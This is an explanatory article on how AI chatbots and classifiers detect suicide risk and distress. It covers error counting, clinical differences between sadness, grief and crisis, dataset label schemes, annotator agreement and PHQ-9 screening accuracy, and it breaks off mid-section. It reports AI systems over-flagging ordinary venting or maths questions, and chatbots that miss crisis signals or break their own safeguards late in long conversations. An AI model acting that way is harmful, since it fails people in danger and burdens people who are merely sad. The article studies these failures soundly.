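# Telling Ordinary Sadness Apart from Crisis in AI Distress Detection

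## What a distress detector does and how its errors are counted

A distress detector is any system that scores or labels a user's words for distress or risk. Some are small classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Others are large language models (LLMs), the type of system that chatbots run on. Chatbot companies use detectors because a few of the people who bring their troubles to chatbots are in danger. Most published work on detectors concerns suicide and self-harm. Detection is hard because far more users are sad, bereaved or just annoyed than in danger, and they sometimes use stronger words than the users who are in danger.

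Here are three invented messages. An office worker types, "They moved the deadline again. This job is killing me, I'm so done." A widow writes, "Eight months since Tom died and I still put out two cups in the morning. I don't know how to do this without him." Someone else writes, late in a long conversation about other things, "My neighbour's going to take the dog. Thank you for all the talks this year. I feel calm about everything now." What should a system do with each message?

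The office worker probably wants sympathy, or help with an email to the manager, and a helpline number would look absurd. The widow has suffered a real loss, and a good reply keeps its focus there. It is unclear from her message whether she is in danger, and a gentle question may be the best way to find out. The message about the dog contains no word for death or harm, but a person who gives away a pet, says thank you and reports a sudden calm may be saying goodbye. The system should ask about that plainly and offer a way to reach human help. A detector that relied on a list of alarming words would flag the message about the deadline and miss the one about the dog.

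Trained models are less crude than word lists, but they also raise false alarms and miss real crises. In an OpenAI community forum thread active in April 2026, a user reported that a mathematics question was flagged for self-harm because of the word "elimination". Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, examined how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health and found that they failed to connect clear signs of a crisis, partly because they treated each message on its own. It called this problem "missed breadcrumbs".

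### From message to action

A distress detector gives a message a score and takes a given action if the score is above a threshold. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers is a simple example. It returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of several categories, including self-harm, and the action is raising the flag. In a sample output from OpenAI's documentation, a text scores 0.95 for hate, which raises the flag, and 0.08 for self-harm, which does not. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to the model, the developer chooses the next step and may filter the content, send it to a reviewer or intervene with the account.

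Chatbot companies have more actions to choose from. The chatbot can ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts or name a helpline, and the app can show a banner with crisis numbers. OpenAI (2025) describes a router that moves conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The most intrusive options are to have a staff member read the conversation or to message a relative. One score can trigger several of these actions, each at its own threshold. Separate thresholds make sense because a banner the user can ignore requires less evidence than a message to a relative.

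Many LLM detectors return a label rather than a number. Their threshold then depends on the wording of their instructions, or on a rule about how many repeated runs must agree.

The process can fail at any step. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) attributes some misses to scoring. Content got past the company's blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and the company was adjusting its thresholds in response. A lawsuit over a teenager's death alleges a failure after scoring. According to the complaint, as reported by PPC Land, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but no safeguard then ended the conversations or directed the teenager to human help. This is one side's account, but if it is right, better scoring would not have prevented the failure. *AI Chatbots Often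 Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) similarly reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often do not refer users to resources.

### Four places to look

The chatbot itself, a separate classifier, an LLM judge that runs afterwards, and human reviewers can all detect distress. The mental-health chatbot Ash uses all four. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, describe how the four fit together.

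The chatbot itself is the first detector. Ash's developers trained it to notice suicidal or self-harming talk during a conversation and to bring up a crisis line such as 988, the US lifeline. General-purpose chatbots work similarly. Anthropic shapes the judgement of its chatbot, Claude, through training that rewards appropriate replies and through a system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation starts.

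The chatbot's advantage over other detectors is context. A question that looks harmless alone can mean something else after the user has spent an hour expressing despair. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to read a request in light of what came before, and using short "safety summaries" to carry over relevant facts from earlier conversations. The stated aim is to do this without overreacting in ordinary chats. But the chatbot's judgement produces no separate score to inspect or adjust, and it can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent and then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own safeguards.

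In Ash, a separate classifier reads the user's text without access to the chatbot's replies or internal state. A first model uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to flag as many possibly relevant messages as it can. A slower LLM then checks these messages and removes those flagged by mistake. If the LLM confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and Ash's replies are monitored more closely for up to five turns. Because the classifier alone controls the banner, the banner can appear while Ash continues an ordinary therapeutic conversation, such as one about a suicidal period years ago. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that also shows a banner with helplines.

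Using two independent detectors helps because they make different mistakes. One Ash user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, suicidal thoughts and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the message because it contained no words about harm. The chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

An LLM judge reviews stored conversations, so it cannot help the user in the moment, but the operator can use it to look for cases the live layers missed. Stamatis and colleagues ran one four times on each conversation. At first, they sent a conversation to clinicians if at least one run was positive and the classifier had not already caught it. That produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so for the next batch the team required three positive runs out of four, without changing the judge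 or its instructions.

Different AI judges apply different thresholds for flagging a crisis, even when nobody has set one. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 as judges of the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged 16.2% of the items, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. Yet the three disagreed on only 6.8% of items about whether a crisis was present, and most of their disagreements were about how well the chatbot had responded. The paper likens the crisis flag to a smoke alarm, in that it indicates whether a human should look.

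In the Ash study, the humans were two psychologists, with a third to resolve disagreements. OpenAI has people review cases during live use. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative in advance as a contact. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be notified. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. The contact receives a brief notice only if the reviewers share the concern, and the notice includes none of the chat. OpenAI concedes that a notice may still not reflect what the person is going through.

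These layers are designed to detect different things. Anthropic's classifier looks for moments when further resources could be useful, and it is designed to flag fiction about suicide. OpenAI's reviewers look for a serious safety concern. If a novelist drafts a chapter about suicide, showing Anthropic's banner would be correct, but sending a notice to the novelist's brother would be a false alarm. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the detector was meant to find.

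### Counting hits and errors

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 conversations, 10 of which are real crises, with these invented results:

| | Real crisis | Not a crisis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The 2 misses are people who indicated in some way that they were in danger and got the chatbot's usual reply. They may have told no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. She had confided in ChatGPT for months while her parents, her best friend and her therapist had no idea how bad things were. ChatGPT recommended 988 to her, so hers was not simply a miss, but nobody who knew her could act on the warning because it stayed inside the chat.

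The 32 are false alarms. They affect people like the office worker, who complains about a deadline and is referred to a suicide hotline, and the widow, who wanted to talk about Tom and is put through a crisis procedure. If the action is to notify a relative, the false alarm frightens the relative too.

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that are real crises, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. It is lower still in conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of real crises that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-crises that it leaves unflagged, here 958 of 990, or 96.8%. Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged conversations that are real crises, here 8 of 40, or 20%. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Foundational Statistical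 Principles in Medical Research* that precision measures what a person with a positive result wants to know, which is how likely the result is to be right.

People often confuse sensitivity with precision. "The detector flags 80% of crises" sounds as if 80% of its flags were crises, but in the table four flags in five are wrong. Doctors make the same mistake. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems on working out a test's precision. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students, and in both groups confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones. The sample was small, but the result fits decades of earlier work, which also found that people reason better from counts of cases than from percentages. That is a good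 reason to draw up the table before quoting any rate.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless here because crises are rare. The detector in the table gets 966 of 1,000 conversations right, so its accuracy is 96.6%. A system that never flags anything would miss all 10 crises but get the other 990 conversations right, giving it an accuracy of 99%. That is higher than the score of the detector that finds eight of the ten people in danger. Google's machine-learning course uses the same 99% case to warn against accuracy wherever one class is rare. Sensitivity shows the problem immediately, since it is zero for a system that never flags anything.

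Published figures do not always follow these definitions. *Copewell* (2026), which presents a wellness-support system built from several AI agents, reports 100% recall on 30 crisis scenarios and 100% precision across 50 test cases. But the 30 scenarios included frustrated exaggeration like the office worker's, which the testers added to provoke false alarms. Those cases are not crises, so 30 out of 30 cannot be recall in the usual sense. The paper also says the system tends to flag exaggeration. Under the table's definitions, each such flag would be a false alarm and would bring precision below 100%, but *Copewell* uses a looser measure, the share of escalations that were "contextually appropriate".

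The counts also depend on whether people label single messages or whole conversations. Someone who sees only the message about the dog may well label it a non-crisis, while someone who reads the whole conversation may not. Someone also has to decide which cases are real crises. Monaghan and colleagues use the example of prostate cancer, where they can treat a biopsy as the truth, but there is no equivalent test for suicidal intent. In practice, the "real crisis" label usually reflects what clinicians concluded from reading the text, so any mistakes they make affect the detector's score.

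Moving the threshold shifts cases between the two rows of the table. A lower threshold catches some crises that would have been missed, but it also raises false alarms on some non-crises that would have been correctly left unflagged. A higher one does the reverse. In the prostate example, the test is PSA density, a blood level adjusted for the size of the prostate. At a cut-off of 0.08, it caught 98% of the significant cancers but correctly cleared only 16% of the men without one. At 0.15, it caught 72% and cleared 57%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) likewise reports that the company has to accept some false positives in its own monitoring to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

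The table doesn't show calibration because it records only whether a conversation was flagged, not its score. A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about one in ten of the conversations it scores at 10% is a real crisis. Good ranking does not guarantee this. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, points out that a model can separate high-risk from low-risk patients perfectly and still give probabilities that are all too high or all too low. A developer can reasonably treat a self-harm score of 0.50 as more worrying than the 0.08 in OpenAI's sample output, but only a comparison with labelled cases can establish whether eight in a hundred texts scored 0.08 really concern self-harm. The "over 90% confidence" in the complaint against OpenAI needs the same check.

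## What separates sadness, venting and grief from acute risk

To call a flag a false alarm, someone must decide that the writer of the message was not in crisis. Clinicians decide this by telling apart states that can sound alike in writing: passing sadness, venting, grief, depression, passive and active suicidal ideation, and planning or intent. These states overlap. A bereaved man can also be depressed, and a woman venting about her job can also be thinking of suicide.

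### Sadness, venting and depression

Passing sadness usually has a cause the person can name, and it lifts as the situation improves or the person adjusts. A student who fails an exam may cry, sleep badly and see no point in studying, yet still enjoy meeting a friend.

Venting lets out anger or frustration, often in words far too strong for the event that set it off, and the rest of the conversation usually makes the exaggeration clear. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chinese group chats on Telegram. One user wrote about dying and suicide, but a friend's reply showed that the user had just lost a game, and psychology experts judged the risk low. In another chat, a user wrote a coded message with no alarming words. The experts judged that risk high because the surrounding messages dwelt on how meaningless life was.

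Context does not always make a message's meaning clear. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset* (2026), which concerns Russian social media posts, records a remark that puzzled an annotator. The writer wished that everyone who had ruined their mental state would pay for their therapy. It reads as a joke, but it leaves unclear whether the writer has a mental health problem. Anger can be just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues list as suicidal ideation a chat in which a user, during an argument, repeats an insult followed by "I don't want to live anymore". The user may have been only angry, but the annotators had no way to check.

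Depression lasts longer than ordinary sadness and disrupts daily life more. American psychiatrists diagnose it with the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which defines a major depressive episode as at least five of nine symptoms, present nearly every day for two weeks. At least one of the five must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven symptoms are changes in appetite or weight, changes in sleep, agitation or slowed movement, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impair daily life.

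A single message rarely contains this much information. "I've been really low" gives no duration, and a reader can easily misjudge impairment. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot safeguard whose rules were settled by two clinicians. The rules count impairment only if it is linked to the person's symptoms or psychological state, so missing work because of a broken leg does not count.

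Experts disagree about whether context should also count. In *The Loss of Sadness* (2007), the sociologist Allan Horwitz and the social work professor Jerome Wakefield argue that psychiatry misreads much normal sadness as disorder. They blame the third edition of the DSM, which in 1980 defined depression by a list of symptoms so that different clinicians would reach the same diagnosis. Apart from an exception for bereavement, the definition ignored why a person was sad. If a man feels low, enjoys nothing, eats little, sleeps badly and cannot concentrate for three weeks after his wife leaves him, his five symptoms qualify as depression, but Horwitz and Wakefield would call them normal sadness. In their account, normal sadness follows a real loss, is roughly in proportion to it, and fades as circumstances improve or the person adapts. They count sadness as a disorder only if the mental mechanisms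 behind it have stopped working as evolution shaped them to and the failure harms the person. They think the error is worst in surveys and screening programmes, where nobody asks why the person is sad.

Critics such as the psychiatrist Ronald Pies reply that an understandable cause does not make a condition healthy. A broken leg is an injury even when the fall is easy to explain. Many of the episodes that clinicians treat follow a divorce, a lost job or some other blow, so a rule that excluded every understandable episode would exclude many people who need help. Proportion is also hard to judge. Clinicians would disagree about how low a man should feel three weeks after his wife leaves, and symptom lists were meant to end that kind of disagreement.

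A detector's developer does not have to settle this argument, because both sides take suicidal thoughts seriously whatever their cause. But a detector has the same problem as the surveys that Horwitz and Wakefield criticise, because it picks up symptoms in text, usually with little information about their cause. If it looks for depression, it will flag many people who are going through ordinary trouble. Depression is also a poor measure of danger. Thoughts of death or suicide are one of its nine symptoms, so a person can be depressed without having them. People can also have suicidal thoughts without being depressed. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that suicidal thoughts can lead to an attempt within minutes, even in people with no history of a psychiatric diagnosis.

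### Grief and the wish for reunion

The exception for bereavement was itself disputed. Under the DSM's fourth edition, clinicians generally did not diagnose major depression in the first two months after a loved one's death unless the bereaved person was severely impaired, preoccupied with worthlessness, suicidal, psychotic or markedly slowed down. The fifth edition, DSM-5, dropped the exclusion in 2013.

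Supporters of the change argued that bereavement should not be treated differently from other losses. Kenneth Kendler, John Myers and Sidney Zisook (2008) compared depression after a death with depression after other stressful events and found far more similarities than differences. Supporters reasoned that if a divorced man with five symptoms has depression, so does a widower with the same five. Wakefield and colleagues had also found the resemblance in *Extending the Bereavement Exclusion for Major Depression to Other Losses* (2007), but they concluded that the divorced man should get the exclusion too. Supporters also feared that clinicians would leave depression untreated because it looked like mourning.

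Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, warned that two weeks of normal mourning could now lead to a diagnosis and a prescription. Some evidence supports this worry. Using a large US survey, Ramin Mojtabai (2011) found that people who had had one brief depressive episode after a death were no more likely to become depressed over the next three years than people who had never had depression. This suggests that the old exclusion for bereavement did pick out a milder group. In a partial concession, DSM-5 includes a note that clinicians should use judgement after any serious loss. According to the note, grief tends to come in waves, often set off by reminders of the dead person, and usually leaves self-esteem intact, while depression is more constant and often brings feelings of worthlessness.

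The dispute was about whether to call mourners ill. It matters less for crisis detection than its intensity suggests, because the exclusion never covered people with suicidal thoughts.

Some mourners do stay stuck in acute grief, and in 2022 a revision of the manual, DSM-5-TR, added a diagnosis for them called prolonged grief disorder. The death must have occurred at least 12 months earlier, or six months for children and adolescents. Nearly every day for the past month, the person must have felt intense longing for the dead person or been preoccupied with thoughts or memories of them. They must also have had at least three of these eight symptoms:

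- a feeling that part of oneself has died
- marked disbelief about the death
- avoidance of reminders that the person is dead
- intense emotional pain, such as anger, bitterness or sorrow
- difficulty returning to relationships and activities
- emotional numbness
- a feeling that life is meaningless
- intense loneliness

Finally, the grief must cause significant distress or impairment, clearly exceed what is expected in the person's culture or religion, and not be better explained by another disorder. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, has a similar diagnosis but requires only six months. For the widow who still puts out two cups eight months after Tom's death, it is therefore too early for the American diagnosis but not for the international one. Neither manual lists suicidal thoughts as a criterion. However, a mourner who says that life is meaningless is describing a symptom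 of grief in words that a detector may well classify as suicidal hopelessness.

The wish to be reunited with the dead is harder still to classify. Suppose the widow writes, "I just want to be with him again." She may mean that she misses Tom or expects to meet him in heaven when she dies of old age, but she may also hope to die soon or be thinking of ending her life. According to the note in DSM-5, a mourner's thoughts of death generally centre on the dead person and may include "joining" them, whereas a depressed person thinks of ending their own life because they feel worthless, undeserving of life or unable to bear the pain. But joining Tom would mean dying, so the widow's sentence could express passive ideation as well as grief. Knowing what she thinks of doing, and when, would help to tell the two apart. "I'll see him again one day" is probably an expression of faith or comfort, but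 "I'll be with him by Christmas" includes a date and calls for a direct question at once.

Some people who post to support others are grieving themselves. *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* describes users who mention a death in the family, an illness or a relative's suicide to comfort someone else. The researchers gave these users a separate label, "suicide indication". Counting them as suicidal would have made each one a false alarm.

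### From passive ideation to a plan

Passive ideation is a wish to be dead or not to wake up, while active ideation is the thought of killing oneself. A person who is planning has begun to decide how, when or where to do it, and a person with intent means to go through with it. The Columbia scale, a widely used clinical interview, covers these in a series of questions ordered by severity. *A Risk Ontology for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Virtual Agents* (2025) treats the risk of suicide as imminent if the person has clear intent, a plan and access to the means.

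Clinicians separate these states because they respond to them differently. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) sets out the usual steps. For passive ideation, a clinician talks with the person, draws up a safety plan with them and arranges follow-up. Once the person is considering a method or has access to one, the clinician should assess them promptly, work to put the means out of reach and consider more intensive care. An attempt, or an immediate plan to make one, is an emergency.

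Passive ideation still needs attention because people can move along this sequence quickly. Krishnan and colleagues point out that bereavement or intoxication can turn thoughts into action before the next scheduled check. Danger can also be hard to see in a person's words. In part of the SuiChat-CN data, 37.6% of the high-risk conversations contained only indirect signals, such as euphemism, slang or sound-alike words.

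### One scale or several

Placing sadness, venting, grief and acute risk on a single scale, from mild sadness to a suicide attempt, can mislead. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, scored 100 transcripts from a German crisis line for young people using the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk, a 16-item checklist. Hopelessness, depression, a suicide plan, a recent loss and a past attempt count three points each, and the other items count one, so a recent loss adds as much to the score as a suicide plan. A total of 4 or less is low risk, and 9 to 11 is high.

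A recent widow who is depressed and hopeless but has no wish to die scores 10 on the checklist, or high risk (3 for the loss, 3 for depression, 3 for hopelessness and 1 for widowhood). A calm man who intends to kill himself and has a plan scores 4, or low risk (1 for the intention and 3 for the plan). In practice, a man with a plan would usually score on other items too, and the checklist is meant to count known risk factors, not to estimate one person's chance of suicide. But the total still wrongly ranks the widow above the man, because points for distress can outweigh the absence of suicidal thoughts. More careful rating cannot fix this, since raters can already agree closely and get the same wrong order. Thomas and colleagues cite a German validation study in which raters' agreement on the total score was 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

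The rules described by Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the components separate. Distress and impairment are each graded none, mild, moderate or high, and the severity is the higher of the two grades, so two high grades still give "high". A message reaches the fifth level, "crisis", only if it contains a crisis signal, such as a mention of lethal means, and such a message is always graded "crisis", whatever the distress. The widow can therefore be graded "high" at most, while the man with the plan is graded "crisis" however calm he sounds. The rules still depend on someone recognising the signal, which is difficult in the message about the neighbour and the dog.

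Krishnan and colleagues make the best case for a single scale. They accept that risk is continuous and changes fast, but argue that a platform needs at least an ordered set of levels to respond proportionately. That is reasonable if the levels measure danger. Distress needs its own measure because it calls for a different response. The widow needs company and perhaps treatment, whether or not she is in danger.

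### Label schemes in use

Researchers who build datasets have to turn these distinctions into labels, and they have done so in different ways.

Wang and colleagues sort chat segments into six categories: no risk, depressive emotion, suicidal ideation, suicidal behaviour, suicide attempt, and suicide induction or verbal aggression. "Depressive emotion" covers loneliness, anxiety and despair without a wish to die. "Suicidal behaviour" covers planning and talk of methods. The sixth category is numbered highest but does not indicate a higher risk to the writer, because it covers users who encourage or bully others towards suicide.

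Krishnan and colleagues sort posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels. "Indicator" covers posts that mention suicide without personal risk, for example out of concern for a friend. "Ideation" covers passive ideation "or significant distress". "Behavior" covers active ideation with signs such as urgency or thoughts of a method, and "Attempt" covers attempts, immediate plans and goodbyes. The second level mixes people who wish they were dead with people who are only very unhappy. This may do little harm on a forum where everyone has come to discuss suicide, but it would do a great deal of harm in ordinary chatbot traffic.

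*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) labels messages by type of crisis but not by severity. Besides "no crisis", its six labels are suicidal ideation, self-harm without any wish to die, panic or acute anxiety, thoughts of hurting other people, distress over drink or drugs, and dangerous behaviour such as reckless driving. Passive and active ideation share one label, so a vague wish not to exist is classified the same way as an explicit plan. Each message gets only one label, even if the user describes both self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

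Going by the written definitions, the same four messages would get these labels:

| What the user describes | Wang and colleagues | Krishnan and colleagues | Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep despair, no wish to die | Depressive emotion | Ideation | No crisis |
| A panic attack | Depressive emotion | Ideation | Anxiety crisis |
| Not wanting to live, no plan | Suicidal ideation | Ideation | Suicidal ideation |
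| Suicidal thoughts with a plan | Suicidal behaviour | Behavior | Suicidal ideation |

Flagging deep despair would thus count as a false alarm under one scheme and a correct detection under another. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing between schemes in *TRUSTMH-BENCH* by testing models separately on the types from *Between Help and Harm* and on severity levels based on the Columbia scale.

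VERA-MH, a test from the mental-health company Spring Health, labels people instead of texts. An LLM plays a user whose profile includes a risk level, and the chatbot under test responds. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used ten profiles with four risk levels: none, low, high and immediate. The "immediate" level marks urgency, which the categories in *Between Help and Harm* do not. A later version, described in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), has 100 profiles: 30 high risk, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none. "High" is now the top level, so results for "high" risk may not be comparable between versions.

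Other schemes leave gaps between their labels. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gives each simulated user an ideation stage (passive ideation with no specific plan) and a planning stage (explicit plans). Someone who actively thinks of suicide but has no plan fits neither stage.

The *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* (2025) labels any mention of a past suicide attempt as "Attempt". A past attempt does raise a person's risk, which is why clinicians ask about it. But this rule gives a user recalling an attempt from years ago the same label as someone who has just made one.

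Annotators also need a rule for messages they cannot interpret, and existing rules conflict. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) tells them to assign no crisis label without clear indicators. Wang and colleagues discard ambiguous samples when annotators cannot agree. The safeguard that Lyu and colleagues tested treats an uncertain crisis signal as present. The widow's "I don't know how to do this without him" could therefore be labeled a non-crisis, discarded or labeled a crisis, depending on the project.

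### How far experts agree on risk

Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If raters agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, two trainee clinical psychologists chose the same one of five severity levels for 59 of 94 messages, or 63%. Their kappa was 0.51, which implies about 24% agreement by chance. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.68 because they were within one level of each other on 89 of the 94 messages.

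Results elsewhere vary widely:

| Study | Raters | Material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 2 trainee clinical psychologists | 94 messages, 5 levels | 0.51; weighted 0.68 |
| Holley and colleagues | 5 clinical experts | 125 synthetic journal entries, 4 levels | 0.54 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 psychology graduate students | 300 chat segments in a pilot, 6 categories | 0.57, rising to 0.73 |
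| *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* | 2 annotators | Single posts | 0.80 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 20 posts, 4 levels | Weighted 0.94 to 0.96 |

The top figure is the least informative. It comes from 20 posts, it includes credit for near misses, and the three psychiatrists work in the same department. Krishnan and colleagues take it only as a sign that clinicians other than the author can follow the written rules. A single psychiatrist labelled the other 496 posts in their dataset.

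Clear rules may help annotators agree. The clinicians in the study by Holley and colleagues had no set procedure, and their kappa was 0.54. The annotators of the *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* worked from written criteria for each level and reached 0.80, though there were only two of them and they rated different material. Wang and colleagues rewrote their guidelines three times during the pilot, and agreement in later checks reached 0.84 to 0.88. High agreement shows that annotators can learn to apply a rule in the same way, but not that the rule identifies the people in danger. The rule that counts any past attempt as "Attempt", for example, is easy to apply consistently whether or not the person is in danger now.

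In the study by Lyu and colleagues, raters agreed more on the type of problem than on its severity. The two trainees chose the same type for 81 of 94 messages, with a kappa of 0.79. But agreement on type also depends on the raters. The messages came from a dataset by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, who had asked four experts with varied backgrounds in psychology, mental health and lived experience to sort 206 inputs by type. The experts' kappa was only 0.55.

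*Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals* (Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which psychotherapists and psychology students judged written case descriptions. Agreement was low in both groups, and lower for "moderate" risk than for "low" or "high" risk. Torino and colleagues plan to test whether the Columbia scale and about five minutes of training improve agreement.

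VERA-MH assigned each simulated user a risk level, and clinicians who read the conversations chose the intended level in 71.6% of 208 ratings. Of the 59 mismatches, 55 were off by one level, and in 53 the clinician rated the risk lower than intended. The LLM playing the users may have expressed their distress too mildly. But real people also hold back, so a clinician or detector that sees only their words may also underestimate the danger.

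Holley and colleagues also asked their clinicians how confident they were in each rating. The clinicians agreed perfectly on the 21 entries with high average confidence. On the 42 entries with low confidence, a third of the total, their agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.12). Testing a detector on those 42 entries means comparing it with a majority vote that another five clinicians might well reverse.

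## What clinical screening questionnaires can and cannot tell

Screening questionnaires remove one source of disagreement between raters because they fix the questions, the possible answers and the arithmetic. A patient ticks boxes, someone adds up the points, and a total at or above a cut-off counts as a positive screen. Researchers have to compare scores with diagnoses to learn what a total means.

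### How researchers validate a cut-off

To validate a questionnaire, researchers recruit people from a stated population, such as adults visiting a family doctor, and ask them to fill in the form. An interviewer, ideally one who doesn't know the scores, then goes through the diagnostic criteria with each person. The researchers treat the interviewer's diagnosis as the truth and calculate sensitivity and specificity at each possible cut-off. The results may not hold for other populations or other kinds of interview.

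The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) is the depression questionnaire that general practices use most. It has nine questions, one for each DSM symptom of major depression, and asks how often each symptom has bothered the person over the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more, the standard cut-off, is a reason to interview the person, not a diagnosis.

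*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled the individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies. About 10% of them had major depression. In 47 of the studies, the diagnosis came from a type of interview designed for trained clinicians, who can follow up on unclear answers. Measured against those interviews, a cut-off score of 10 on the questionnaire correctly identified 85% of people with major depression (sensitivity) and 85% of people without it (specificity).

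When the PHQ-9 was compared with interviews that a layperson reads from a script, its sensitivity was only 64% and its specificity was 88%. The questionnaire was the same, so Negeri and colleagues think the interviews explain the low sensitivity. Scripted interviews diagnose depression in a substantial number of people whom a clinician would not diagnose, and when the PHQ-9 does not flag these people, it appears to have missed them.

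An earlier analysis by the same group, *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (2019), found a slightly higher sensitivity, 88%, and the same specificity, 85%. If 1,000 people fill in the form and 100 of them are depressed, then at those rates 88 of the 100 score 10 or more and 12 score lower. Of the 900 who are not depressed, 15% also score 10 or more, which makes 135 false alarms. The clinic then has 223 people to interview, and only 39% of them are depressed.

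Other cut-offs give the clinic a different mix of errors. These counts apply the 2021 rates to the same 1,000 people:

| PHQ-9 cut-off | Depressed people found | Depressed people missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 98 | 2 | 423 | 19% |
| 8 | 92 | 8 | 234 | 28% |
| 10 | 85 | 15 | 135 | 39% |
| 12 | 75 | 25 | 90 | 45% |
| 15 | 52 | 48 | 36 | 59% |

The cut-off of 10 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Choosing a cut-off by this sum weights a point of each equally, regardless of how much harm a miss or a false alarm does. Negeri and colleagues used this method as a reference point, but they write that there is no clinical reason to choose a cut-off this way. They advise clinics to weigh the benefits and harms at each cut-off and to consider how many interviews they have the resources to conduct.

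Good accuracy does not guarantee that screening helps anyone. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one trial that had randomly assigned people to be screened or not, using the PHQ-9 or a nearly identical eight-item version. The participants had recently had serious heart trouble. Only 7% scored 10 or more, which left fewer than 40 positive screens in each screened group. The trial found no benefit, but with so few people to treat, it was very unlikely to detect one.

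### The same cut-off in different populations

A cut-off can perform very differently in two groups that look similar. Patrick and Connick (2019), in *Psychometric properties of the PHQ-9 depression scale in people with multiple sclerosis*, reviewed two studies that tested a cut-off of 10 against the same diagnostic interview. Sensitivity was about 95% in both, but specificity was 86% among patients at a Canadian hospital clinic and only 61% among people living in the community around Seattle. Both samples had fewer than 170 people, so chance may account for part of the gap. A service that expected 86% specificity and got 61% would have almost three times as many false alarms as it planned for.

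Some differences between groups are too small to matter. In the data that Negeri and colleagues pooled, the cut-off with the highest combined accuracy was 11 for women and 9 for men. But using 10 for everyone lowered combined accuracy by at most a point or two, so they saw no reason for separate cut-offs. Only measurement in each group can show whether a difference is large enough to act on.

### Why positive screens do not count cases

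Researchers often report the share of people who score 10 or more on the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) as the share who are depressed. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, checked this practice on 9,242 participants in 44 studies who had also had the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, which experienced diagnosticians conduct. They found that 24.6% of participants scored 10 or more on the questionnaire, while 12.1% had major depression according to the interview.

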